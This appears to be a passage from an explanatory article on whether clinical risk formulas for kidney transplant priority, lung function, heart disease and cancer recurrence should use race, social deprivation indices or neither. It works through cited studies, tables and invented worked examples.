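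This does not show that the creatinine equation measures kidney function better. The time between reaching an estimated kidney function of 20 and starting dialysis also depends on how quickly a patient's kidneys fail, so even a perfect measurement could leave a racial gap. An earlier study led by Ku suggested instead letting Black patients join the transplant waiting list at a slightly higher level of kidney function. That would keep the medical estimate separate from the decision about priority, but it would require hospitals to use race openly.

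### A score that never used race

The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, or EPTS, has never had race as an input. It uses age, diabetes, time on dialysis and whether the patient has had a previous organ transplant. For someone without diabetes or a previous transplant, the formula in OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) reduces to:

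raw EPTS = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.130 if never on dialysis

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ages below 25 count as 25. A higher value means a shorter expected life after the transplant. OPTN converts the value into a percentile among everyone on the waiting list, and candidates in the best 20% get priority for the best 20% of kidneys.

Take two 50-year-olds without diabetes. One has never been on dialysis and the other has had 627 days of it, or 1.72 years:

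never on dialysis: 0.047 × 25 + 0.130 = 1.305

627 days: 0.047 × 25 + 0.315 × ln(2.72) = 1.490

The difference is 0.185. Each year of age adds 0.047, so the time on dialysis counts as much as being 3.9 years older. The second candidate could also lose priority for the best kidneys. In one of OPTN's examples, a raw value of 1.440 corresponds to a score of 18%, so 1.490 must be close to the 20% cut-off.

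*Association between ethnicity and kidney transplant waitlist outcomes beyond estimated post-transplant survival* (Homkrailas and Bunnapradist, 2021) covers 114,806 people who joined the waitlist for a first kidney between 2015 and 2018. Black candidates who had started dialysis before joining had been on it for a median of 627 days. Black candidates were also less likely to have joined before starting dialysis and more likely to have diabetes, so one would expect their estimated post-transplant survival scores to be worse.

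| | White candidates | Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 57 | 53 |
| Diabetes | 40.5% | 48.4% |
| Joined the list before dialysis | 47.9% | 23.0% |
| Median time on dialysis, if already started | 384 days | 627 days |
| Median EPTS (lower is better) | 41% | 40% |
| In the best 20% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| In the worst 20% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

The medians are almost identical because Black candidates were younger. A four-year age difference changes the formula's result by 0.188, which almost cancels the 0.185 from the example. Black candidates were also slightly more likely to qualify for priority for the best kidneys. Dialysis time and diabetes can both act as proxies for race, but here they did not give Black candidates a worse average score.

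The result is reassuring about who gets priority, but it doesn't rule out a racial effect from dialysis time. If Black and white candidates had been the same age, with all their other differences unchanged, Black candidates would have had worse scores on average. Black candidates were younger partly because Black patients tend to develop kidney failure earlier in life. An audit that compared only the medians would miss both points. Equal scores also aren't necessarily equally accurate. Checking their accuracy would require following recipients after their transplants, but this study followed candidates on the waiting list.

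Diabetes has a much larger effect than dialysis. For the 50-year-old with 627 days of dialysis, it would add 0.79 to the raw value, as much as being nearly 17 years older. The 52-year-old woman with a diabetes diagnosis would miss the best 20% even if she had never needed dialysis. Her raw value would be 1.908, and in OPTN's examples a value of 1.869 corresponds to a score of 32%. Finding her a doctor earlier might have shortened her time on dialysis, but it would not have put her in the priority group unless it had also prevented the diabetes.

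Time on dialysis also counts as waiting time, which moves candidates up the list within each EPTS group. Because the EPTS affects only offers of the best fifth of kidneys, a long period on dialysis improves a candidate's rank for the other four-fifths.

### What the lung equations assume

A spirometer measures lung function directly, whereas the kidney formulas estimate kidney function. The patient blows into the device, which records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in the whole breath (FVC). An equation predicts these values for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and the doctor compares the patient's results with the prediction.

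In 1974, a study of asbestos workers proposed a correction for Black Americans' lower average lung test results, and in 1978 a US workplace rule for the cotton industry required one. Adibi and Sadatsafavi explain that the rule was meant to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants because of their test results. For patients, however, a lower standard could lead a doctor to dismiss the effects of polluted air or dangerous work as normal.

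In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published equations with separate standards for four racial or ethnic groups. Its 2022 equation, GLI-Global, replaced them with one standard that gave each group equal weight. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that any averaged standard implies an assumption about why the groups differ, whether or not its developers intended one, although people often describe this approach as free of such assumptions.

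Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 2012 equations expect 4.0 litres from a healthy white man and 3.4 litres from a Black man of the same age and height. Part of the difference may come from harmful exposures, such as pollution, and part from body shape or other causes. To remove only the part due to exposures, the standard for the Black man should rise by that part of the 0.6 litres. If the new standard is 3.77 litres, the share it assumes is:

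(3.77 − 3.40) / (4.00 − 3.40) = 0.62

Adibi and Sadatsafavi made this comparison for 9,878 American adults in a national health survey, using where each person's result fell relative to the standard. They found that using GLI-Global amounts to assuming that 62% of the Black–white gap in FEV1 comes from exposures and other social conditions. For Asian adults, the figure was 39%. These percentages resulted from giving four groups equal weight, not from evidence about pollution or poverty.

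An earlier study by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others estimated that social determinants actually accounted for 26.3% of the Black–white gap and 6.6% of the Asian–white gap. If those estimates are right, the averaged standard is too high for Black patients. Suppose the Black man in the example blows 3.2 litres:

| Standard | Expected volume | Patient's result as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 2012 | 3.40 litres | 94% |
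| Assuming 26.3% of the gap is social | 3.56 litres | 90% |
| Averaged, 2022 | 3.77 litres | 85% |
| White, 2012 | 4.00 litres | 80% |

The same breathing test result could count as healthy or as a sign of disease, depending on the standard. But the 26.3% figure is probably less certain than it looks, because surveys record people's current circumstances, such as income, which are a poor guide to the air they breathed as children, when their lungs were developing.

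Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that choosing between the standards by how well they predict illness and death can be misleading. They invented a deliberately absurd equation that sets the same expected FEV1 for everybody, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, it predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for GLI-Global and 0.604 for the race-specific equations. Lung volume falls with age and old people are more likely to die, so the results of an equation that doesn't adjust for age also reflect how old people are, which improves its predictions of death.

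Race could have a similar effect. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, so a standard that gives them lower scores may predict deaths better partly because the score is a proxy for poverty or worse access to care. Doctors can still use the averaged score for prognosis, since patients with the same score were found to have the same outlook whatever their race. That finding is weaker evidence about how much lung disease a Black patient has.

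A more direct approach is to look for the factors that race stood in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ARC. The study used data on 159,893 people aged 40 to 80 in Britain and the United States who had never smoked and had no lung disease or recent symptoms. The researchers fitted a regression of lung volume on race, age and sex, then added other variables and measured how much the race coefficient shrank. With adjustment for age and sex alone, Black participants' forced vital capacity (FVC) was 871 millilitres lower than white participants' in the British data and 687 millilitres lower in the American data.

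Height explained only 17% of the gap in Britain and 5% in the United States. Sitting height, roughly the length of the head and trunk, explained a further 8% in Britain and 26% in the United States. If two people are the same height, the one with longer legs has less room for lungs. (The American 26% is unrelated to the 26.3% for social determinants.) Like the sickle cell test, sitting height is correlated with race but has its own connection to the outcome.

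Measures of income, education, smoke and pollution explained little more of the racial differences once the model included height and sitting height. Without the body measurements, social variables explained 6% to 8% of the differences in the British data and 10% to 38% in the American data. Their apparent contribution therefore depends on which variables enter the model first. If poor nutrition or illness in childhood affected how people grew, adjusting for sitting height would hide some of the harm caused by poverty. Shah and colleagues make a similar point, and warn that current exposures may not capture the effects of lifetime exposure.

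They also built a new equation that included sitting height and waist circumference. For Black participants, its average error was 13% lower than GLI-Global's in the British data and 24% lower in the American data. They then refitted each version of their equation with race included to see how much it added. In the American data, race reduced the error for Black participants by 29.5% when the equation had only standing height, but by just 0.9% when it also had sitting height and waist circumference.

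In the British data, race still reduced the error by 40.3% after accounting for the same measurements, so those measurements missed something important. Waist size is also an awkward input, because a healthy standard should not change whenever a patient gains weight. A more accurate prediction of lung volume in apparently healthy people is not necessarily a better guide to disease, since some of them may have undiagnosed damage.

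Shah and colleagues then tried a social variable, immigration status. It improved predictions for Black and Asian participants in Britain, where the average error for Black participants fell from 0.65 to 0.51 litres. In the American data, the British equation barely changed the error for Black participants and raised the error for Hispanic participants from 0.38 to 0.55 litres. Sitting height had improved predictions for Black participants in both countries, but the relationship between immigration status and lung function depended on who had migrated and from where.

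## Does replacing race with social determinants make predictions fairer?

Attempts to replace race with social variables in other formulas, mostly for heart disease, have had mixed results, like those for immigration status and lung function. In the largest recent studies, social variables changed the predictions very little, even where the formula badly underestimated Black patients' risk.

### Early results from heart disease

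The heart failure score that added three points for "nonblack" patients predicts death in hospital. Matthew Segar and colleagues (2022) tried to improve on it with random forests trained on 123,634 patients from an American registry. The Hospitalist reports that the new models had a C-index of 0.81 for Black patients and 0.82 for others, compared with 0.69 for the old score in both groups. The new models did equally well with and without race as an input.

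The team then added data on each patient's zip code, such as average income, unemployment, empty homes and the share of adults without a high-school diploma. This improved predictions only for Black patients, with a net reclassification improvement of 0.22. To calculate this, researchers take the patients who died and subtract the share whose predicted risk fell from the share whose predicted risk rose. They do the reverse for survivors and add the two results. The maximum is 2, so 0.22 is a modest gain.

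Five of the zip code variables were among the 20 strongest predictors of death for Black patients, and together they accounted for 11.6% of the risk. For other patients, the only one in the top 20 was the share of residents over 65, which accounted for 0.5%. Because the variables describe zip codes rather than individual patients, the study can't show whether the extra risk applied only to poor patients or to everyone living in a poor area. Two editors at the journal that published the study were more confident, writing that the approach "obviates race and ethnicity in risk prediction".

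A year later, Arnab Ghosh and colleagues found no such benefit. They studied 11,638 Black and white adults in REGARDS, a long-running American study of stroke. US guidelines then relied on the pooled cohort equations, which estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with a separate formula for each combination of race and sex. The team refitted the equations with race, without race, and with social variables in place of race. Healio's *Removing race from heart disease risk calculator does not impact ASCVD prediction* (2023) gives the C-statistics.

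| Participants | With race | Without race | Social variables instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Black men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| White women | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| White men | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Calibration tests found no significant errors in any group with any version of the formula. Ghosh told Healio that race probably affects heart disease through things the formula already contains. If people can't get to a doctor or pay for medication, their blood pressure and diabetes go untreated, and the formula includes both. Ghosh thinks social variables added nothing for the same reason. In the invented clinic's terms, c was close to zero once the model included the clinical measurements, so race and income explained little more. The predictions could still differ by race because they use blood pressure and diabetes, which differ by race.

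MDedge's *No Impact of Race on Cardiovascular Risk Calculations* says the study was limited because it included only people who had agreed to take part and may have missed some of the social influences on heart disease.

Social variables did not improve accuracy in intensive care either. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) linked the records of 42,665 patients in Boston to three databases of local conditions, the largest with 1,329 variables. The social variables were added to the hospital data to predict death in hospital, death within a year and unplanned readmission within 30 days. The AUC did not improve for any of these outcomes, nor for readmission in a separate national data set of 13,324 patients.

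Adding social variables to the models had an inconsistent effect on calibration. In 27 comparisons for Black patients with diabetes, it significantly reduced the calibration error in two and significantly increased it in three. The social data were also coarse. One database described whole counties and contained only 56 different sets of values, so thousands of patients shared the same entries. The study had no measure of a patient's own income or education.

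### PREVENT and its deprivation index

According to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs*, the race-free equations that replaced the pooled cohort equations estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure over 10 and 30 years for people aged 30 to 79. Men and women have separate equations. The basic version uses age, cholesterol, blood pressure, body-mass index, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication. Doctors can add a test of long-term blood sugar, a urine test and the patient's zip code, which the calculator converts into a Social Deprivation Index (SDI) score.

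Gauen, Petito and colleagues, in *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (2026), tested both versions on 161,202 people aged 30 to 39 in Southern California who belonged to Kaiser Permanente, a large health system. The last two columns below show the predicted risk of cardiovascular disease divided by the observed risk, so 1 is ideal and a number below 1 means the equations underestimated risk.

| Members | In the two most deprived tenths of areas | Without SDI | With SDI |
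|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25.3% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| White | 7.1% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 9.4% | 0.96 | 0.94 |

PREVENT predicted only about half of Black members' actual risk (confidence interval 0.48 to 0.65), and the index barely helped. The C-statistics did not reflect this underprediction. They ranged from 0.68 to 0.72, and Black members' 0.72 was among the highest.

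Giving the SDI more weight would not solve this. Black and Hispanic members lived in similarly deprived areas, but 1.4% of Black members developed cardiovascular disease within ten years, about twice the rate in every other group. A weight large enough to correct the estimates for Black members would make estimates for Hispanic members far too high. Neighbourhood deprivation, as the SDI measures it, was a poor proxy for whatever caused the extra risk among Black members.

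The cause remains unclear. Gauen and colleagues suggest that a zip code misses much of a person's own disadvantage, and they had no data on individual circumstances. Differences in treatment or in how doctors recorded the outcomes may also have contributed. The study included only members of the health system, so it provides little evidence about uninsured people. It also excluded members without the necessary blood tests. Few people in their thirties come close to the usual treatment thresholds, which limits the immediate harm. Gauen and colleagues also note that studies of wider age ranges found smaller racial differences in calibration.

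*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* covered more than 361,000 patients and found calibration slopes near 1 in most racial and ethnic groups, while the older pooled cohort equations substantially overestimated risk in every group. But *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* found that PREVENT generally overestimated risk for Asian adults and underestimated it for Pacific Islander and white adults, so a result from one health system may not hold in another.

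Retraining the equations doesn't seem to make social variables more useful. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, refitted the equations with and without social variables, using the records of 554,675 American adults. Adding the variables mostly made small differences to accuracy and calibration, some for the better and some for the worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that PREVENT is fair across groups. That seems generous, because at the 25th percentile of predicted risk, 1.5% of people with public insurance had a heart attack, stroke or similar event within ten years, compared with 0.7% of people with private insurance.

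The problem may be that most of these studies use data on places instead of individuals. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026) used individual data on poverty, education, home ownership and employment. They followed 1,998 Black and white adults in Baltimore, 39% of whom were poor or nearly so. All four measures predicted death from cardiovascular disease after adjustment for age and sex. After adjustment for the PREVENT estimate, only unemployment clearly did, with 3.4 times the rate of cardiovascular death.

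Even this strong association hardly improved the predictions. Adding unemployment raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.79 for Black participants and from 0.75 to 0.79 for white participants, and neither change was statistically significant. With only 53 deaths in that analysis, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. It did not test calibration or count nonfatal heart attacks. Nearly half of the unemployed participants said they were out of work because of disability or poor health, so unemployment may partly have been a proxy for illness that PREVENT doesn't measure.

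Downie and colleagues describe earlier research as inconclusive. In one study of several cohorts, adding data on people's own circumstances to PREVENT and the SDI improved calibration. The gains so far have been small, but they are a reason to collect better data.

### How a neighbourhood gets its score

An area-level index combines several statistics about a place, usually from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Developers mostly designed these indices to help officials decide where to send resources. Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues describe in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms* how researchers later adopted them to predict individuals' health. Some indices include the area's racial make-up.

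| Index | Original purpose | What goes into it | Includes racial composition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Deprivation Index (SDI) | Measuring access to health care | Poverty, education, employment, home ownership, overcrowding, family type and access to a car | No |
| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Planning for disasters | 16 variables in four themes | Yes, in one theme |
| Index of Concentration at the Extremes (ICE) | Measuring racial and economic segregation | Numbers of affluent white and poor non-white residents | Yes, in the formula itself |

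The SVI has 16 variables, according to *Validating the Social Vulnerability Index for alternative geographies in the United States* (2025). In the version Yang and colleagues used, the four themes were socioeconomic status, household composition and disability, minority status and language, and housing and transport. A developer who puts the overall SVI into a model therefore gives the model direct information about race. Using only the socioeconomic theme would avoid this, although that theme is still correlated with race.

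The version of the ICE that Foryciarz and colleagues describe is:

ICE = (affluent white residents − poor non-white residents) / all residents

Two equally poor areas can have different ICE scores solely because of their residents' race. In an area of 4,000 people with 2,000 poor residents and no affluent ones, the ICE is 0 if all the poor residents are white and −2,000/4,000, or −0.5, if none of them are.

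An index can be closely associated with race without including it. Across American census tracts, which are small areas of roughly similar population, the SDI and the ICE correlate at about 0.8 in magnitude. Some of that correlation comes from income, which both measure.

An index that includes racial composition can make it look as though social conditions have replaced race in a model. *Race Versus Social Determinants of Health in COVID-19 Hospitalization Prediction* (Howell, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied 2,745 patients with COVID-19, 47% of them Black. A model based on weight, blood pressure and blood tests predicted who would need hospital care with an AUC of 0.767. Adding race raised this to 0.777, while adding social variables raised it to 0.809. Adding both raised it to 0.811, so race added almost nothing to the social variables. But those variables included the Social Vulnerability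 Index (SVI), which gave the model some information about the racial make-up of each patient's neighbourhood even when race was left out. The social variables may well have been better predictors than race, but the study didn't cleanly separate the two. Separate models for each race also had a lower AUC for Black patients (0.781) than for white patients (0.821).

Any area-level index also gives wealthy and poor neighbours the same score. Suppose two zip codes have the same number of adults, and 40% are poor in the first and 10% in the second. Being poor adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of heart disease, and the neighbourhood itself has no effect. A model that uses only the zip code will add the average for each place, which is 2 points in the first and 0.5 in the second. A wealthy man in the first zip code gets 2 points when he should get 0, and a poor woman in the second gets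 0.5 when she should get 5. A fifth of all the poor adults live in the second zip code.

These errors can differ by race. Suppose a third of the adults in the first zip code are Black and the rest are white, and that 60% of the Black adults and 30% of the white adults are poor. On average, the model should add 3 points for Black adults and 1.5 for white adults, but it adds 2 for both. The model therefore still underestimates Black residents' risk, even though the index carries some information about race.

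Treating an average for a place as a fact about a person is called the ecological fallacy. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* cites it as a drawback of PREVENT's index, and that study's model uses race as an input instead. Smaller areas reduce the problem. Foryciarz and colleagues point out that census tracts are more consistent than zip codes, which exist for delivering mail and can combine quite different neighbourhoods. But even with smaller areas, a patient's current address may matter less than where she lived at 30, because kidney disease can take decades to develop.

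An area score can still reflect things that a patient's own income doesn't, such as air pollution or distance from a clinic. Whether it belongs in a formula depends on whether those things are what affect the outcome.

### When high risk earns treatment, and when it costs an organ

A deprivation index can help a patient in one clinic and harm her in another. Suppose a doctor offers statins, which lower cholesterol, to anyone with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 7.5%. A woman's estimate is 7.2%, but the index raises it to 7.7% because she lives in a deprived area, so the doctor offers her statins.

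Now suppose she needs a kidney, and the transplant system ranks candidates by their predicted chance of surviving five years. The same index lowers hers from 80% to 78%, which puts her behind a candidate from a wealthier area at 79%. In both cases the index predicts worse health for someone from a deprived neighbourhood, and it may be right. A test of calibration would not show that the first use helps her get treatment while the second keeps her from getting it.

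The current US scores for kidney recipients and donors don't include a deprivation index, so the second case is hypothetical, but a hospital building its own model of transplant outcomes could easily add one.

The effect can also vary between organs. Livers go to the most urgent patients, so an index that raised a patient's predicted risk of death would move her up the list. Lung allocation counts both urgency and survival after transplant, so the same index could raise the urgency part of her score and lower the survival part.

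Whether an error helps or harms patients also depends on how the prediction is used. Underestimating Black patients' risk can keep them from getting heart treatment, but in a system that favours patients expected to live longer, it would move them up the list, as it did in the kidney simulation with the Cox model.

Preventive care can depend heavily on the risk formula, as the change from the pooled cohort equations to PREVENT shows. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* (Wright, McCoy et al., 2025) applied both to 50,123 primary care patients in Nashville, using the SDI for nearly all of them. The average estimated risk was 7.5% with the pooled cohort equations and 3.6% with PREVENT. Among patients not yet taking statins, the number who qualified at the 7.5% threshold was 78% lower with PREVENT overall and 81% lower for Black patients.

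Some cardiologists have proposed lowering the threshold to make up for this. At a threshold of 3%, 33% more white patients would qualify than under the old equations, but 5% fewer Black patients would. Including the SDI lowered estimates only for patients who weren't Black, which reduced Black patients' relative disadvantage but didn't get them any more care.

Wright and colleagues did not follow patients to see who had a heart attack, so they can't say whether those who lost eligibility needed the drugs. The old equations overestimated risk, so some of the lost prescriptions would have been unnecessary. Britain's QRISK calculator takes a different approach by combining neighbourhood deprivation, which it has used since 2007, with ethnicity, which it added in 2008.

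Mistakes in allocating organs also do more harm, because an organ given to one patient can't go to another. Someone who takes a statin she doesn't need may get muscle pain, but she doesn't deprive another patient of the drug.

Foryciarz and colleagues advise developers to ask whether using a social variable would reinforce an unjust situation. The reason for a patient's high risk may not matter much when prescribing statins, because someone at high risk usually has more to gain from the drug whether the cause is poverty or an inherited condition. But it matters a great deal when deciding who gets a transplant. If a woman's expected survival is low because she can't afford anti-rejection drugs, the hospital could help her pay for them, and the prediction that counted against her might no longer be true.

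## Should race be left out, put in, or used only for checking?

Social variables have rarely added as much predictive accuracy as race did in older formulas. A developer whose race-neutral model underestimates Black patients' risk can accept the error, add race to the model, or keep race out and look for another fix. The best choice depends on what causes the error and how the hospital uses the prediction.

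### The case against race as an input

Vyas and colleagues object to race adjustments mainly because many may direct care away from patients who already get less of it, but they would allow adjustments that relieved inequities. Vyas's coauthor David Jones objects more broadly in The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, saying that race-adjusted tools sort patients into "buckets" and apply a population average to an individual "in a simple-minded way". Jessica Cerdeña, another critic, adds that the race patients report may not match how other people treat them. If racism is what harms their health, self-reported race is the wrong input for the formula.

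Crude categories make race a weaker predictor, but not a useless one. Public insurance is also a crude category, since it covers both someone who has been poor all her life and someone who lost a job last month. A regression gives noisy inputs like these less weight. Some patients will still fit their category badly and get a less accurate estimate, but that can happen with any input.

Jones also argues that when doctors use race, people take it as a sign that race is real, which encourages its use elsewhere. Better calibration wouldn't prevent that. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, list a loss of patients' trust as another possible harm, but say they know of no direct evidence for it. In the survey of adults in 43 countries, three-quarters were comfortable with race as a predictor.

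Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023) argue in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* that doctors should stop using race as a stand-in for biology and consider racism and social conditions instead. They call this a "race-aware" approach, although other researchers use that term for a model with race as an input. The heart disease studies show that it is hard to account for racism and social conditions with the social data hospitals have now.

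### The case for it

In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022) accept that race is an imperfect measure and do not claim that it causes disease. They argue that race only has to be associated with an outcome to help predict it, and that doctors who ignore a useful association will treat some patients wrongly.

Suppose the invented clinic can offer extra monitoring that is worthwhile for anyone whose risk of losing the kidney is above 14%. The model without race puts publicly insured patients at 15.0% and privately insured patients at 11.2%, so only the publicly insured get monitoring. A model with race would benefit patients of both races. It would put white patients with public insurance at 12%, sparing them monitoring they would be better off without, and Black patients with private insurance at 16%, so they would get the monitoring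 they need.

To put this in numbers, count the benefit of monitoring someone who would otherwise lose the kidney as 1. The net benefit of monitoring people with risk r is then r − 0.14 on average, and the net benefit of not monitoring them is 0. With race, the clinic can choose separately for each group. Without it, the clinic has to make one choice for everyone with the same insurance:

average of max(r − 0.14, 0) ≥ max(average r − 0.14, 0)

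For publicly insured patients, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.01. The left side can never be smaller, because a clinic that knows race can still make the same choice for everyone. Manski and colleagues prove this for any choice between two treatments and any predictor.

The proof depends on assumptions that real hospitals may not meet. It assumes that doctors know the true risk in each group, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters to patients, and that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's. The last assumption is false for organs. If the clinic were allocating kidneys, better information could raise the total benefit and still leave Black candidates with fewer kidneys.

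The same adjustment for race can help patients in one decision and harm them in another. The race coefficient in the old kidney formula delayed when Black patients began accruing waiting time for a transplant. But Manski and colleagues cite evidence that it narrowed a racial gap in prescriptions of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors may withhold when kidney function looks too low.

Manski and colleagues think the two sides of this debate often have different goals. One side wants the best care for the individual patient, and the other wants to eliminate racial disparities. The second goal can itself be ambiguous. Manski (2025) points out in *What is the general Welfare?* that if a treatment works better in one group, treatment rates and health cannot both be equal across groups.

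Manski has asked opponents of using race to explain why doctors may use other characteristics they observe but not this one. Manski and colleagues quote one answer, from Briggs, that race "is not the same as every other covariate" because it stands in for so many other causes, many of them probably social. That is a reason to handle race carefully, but it doesn't explain why a patient should accept a less accurate estimate.

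Manski told The EDU Ledger that medicine might need race for perhaps another twenty years, until researchers can measure people's environments and genes better. Jones doubts that researchers will make the effort, because "It's so easy just to use race."

### What race changed in a cancer model

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, compared models with and without race for 4,230 patients in Southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could monitor high-risk patients more closely. It returned in 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients and 9.5% of white patients.

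The team used a low threshold of 5% because missing a recurrence does much more harm than ordering an unnecessary test. In the table, missed recurrences are given as a share of the patients whose cancer returned, and false alarms as a share of the patients whose cancer didn't.

| Patients | Missed, without race | Missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
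| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

Adding race mostly changed whose recurrences the model missed. Overall, the model missed 7.2% of recurrences without race and 7.3% with it. Based on each group's recurrence rate, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences in white patients and about ten fewer in all other groups combined, including only one fewer in Black patients. The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points for missed recurrences but widened from 5.6 to 17.8 points for false alarms.

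The clearest improvement was in calibration. Without race, the calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51, which means the model understated the differences between high-risk and low-risk Black patients. With race, the slope was 1.09. But the AUC for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76, so the model became worse at ranking them by risk. This drop still counts towards a reduction in bias in the study, because it brought the AUC for Black patients closer to the other groups' AUCs.

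Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model catches against the unnecessary tests it leads to. Adding race to the model raised net benefit, as a share of the maximum possible, from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients and from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. Net benefit fell from 62.7% to 60.4% for white patients and from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, closely monitoring everybody would have achieved 67.5%, more than any of the models.

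The study concludes that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients. For Black patients, the calibration results support this better than the net benefit results do.

The team also fitted a separate model for each racial group. These models gave the most equal results, missing between 8.3% and 9.5% of recurrences in every group, but they missed more overall (8.5%). The AUC also fell for the two smallest minority samples, from 0.79 to 0.74 for Black patients and from 0.72 to 0.68 for Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. Only about 60 people in the latter group had a recurrence, which is very little data for a separate model. Manski's proof assumes that doctors already know each group's true risk, so it avoids this problem.

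### Large errors that change few decisions

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) asked how often race would change a doctor's recommendation. They took standard models that include race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and assumed that the models' estimates were correct. They then averaged race out of the estimates and compared the results with the originals.

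Without race, the estimates were badly wrong for some groups. Even so, 98% of people would get the same recommendation with or without race for cardiovascular disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. If correctly treating one person with the disease is worth 1 before costs, including race added a net benefit of 2.0 per 10,000 people for cardiovascular disease, 0.49 for breast cancer and 1.76 for lung cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any disease.

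The gains from including race are small because race changes the decision only for people near the threshold, who have little to gain or lose. For statins, the benefits equal the drawbacks at a risk of 7.5%, so treating someone with risk r has a net value of r − 0.075. If a woman's true risk is 8% but a model without race estimates 7%, she misses a net benefit of only 0.005. If a model estimates someone's risk at 20% instead of 30%, the advice stays the same because both are above the threshold.

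Mistakes do more harm when treatment is scarce. Suppose there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%. A patient with a 13% risk, whose risk the model estimated at 11%, would lose 0.13 − 0.075 = 0.055, eleven times as much as the woman in the first example. With this cut-off, Coots and colleagues found that including race raised the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, on top of the 533 from the model without race. But some patients from other groups, with risks between 7.5% and 12%, would lose a drug that would have helped them.

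Organ allocation has the same problem. The study can't show whether race matters in a particular organ formula, because its results depend on the assumption that the models with race are right. If the recorded outcome understates illness in one group, adding race could make the predictions more misleading.

Even a small average gain of 2 per 10,000 would add up to 10,000 units of benefit among 50 million adults. Someone who objects to race in medicine could still reasonably think that benefit too small to justify including race.

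### Diagnosis, forecasts and rationing

Basu (2023), in *Use of race in clinical algorithms*, separates diagnostic models, which describe a patient's present condition, from prognostic models, which forecast what will happen. Basu, a health economist, judges both by equality of opportunity, the principle that circumstances outside people's control shouldn't hold them back. This is broader than the computer scientists' test of the same name.

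A diagnostic model estimates whether a patient already has a disease. If harmful circumstances have made the disease more common in one group, a model that doesn't account for the difference will miss more cases in that group. According to Healthcare Economist, Basu concludes that leaving race out of any diagnostic model, and out of some prognostic ones, will perpetuate inequities.

Including race can raise a different problem when a forecast decides who gets a resource. Inverse gives Basu's example of predicting whether a patient will live with or without a kidney transplant. Basu argues that differences due to people's future efforts shouldn't affect what they get now, because everyone should have the chance to improve their health, whether or not they take it. Suppose transplanted kidneys fail sooner on average in Black recipients, partly because more of them miss doses of their medication.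 A race coefficient would then worsen the forecast even for a Black candidate who would never miss a dose.

The GUIDE panel makes a slightly different distinction, following *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020). It separates predictions that help patients make their own decisions from those used to decide who gets a good or a penalty. A man considering a prostate biopsy wants an accurate estimate, because both too much and too little testing could harm him, whereas a man waiting for a kidney wants whatever estimate puts him higher on the list.

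The panel had 14 experts, and at least 75% of those voting had to support each of its 31 statements. For patients' own decisions, it would allow race only if race has a reliable effect that other available information doesn't capture and that is large enough to change some decisions. For scarce resources, the main test is whether including race would reduce disparities. The panel also says hospitals should tell patients when a model uses race.

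Ladin and colleagues illustrate the second rule with a programme to prevent diabetes. Among people with raised blood sugar, Black patients are about 35% more likely than white patients to develop the disease. If the programme enrolled the quarter of patients at highest risk, Black patients would get 31% of the places with a model that left out race and 51% with one that included it.

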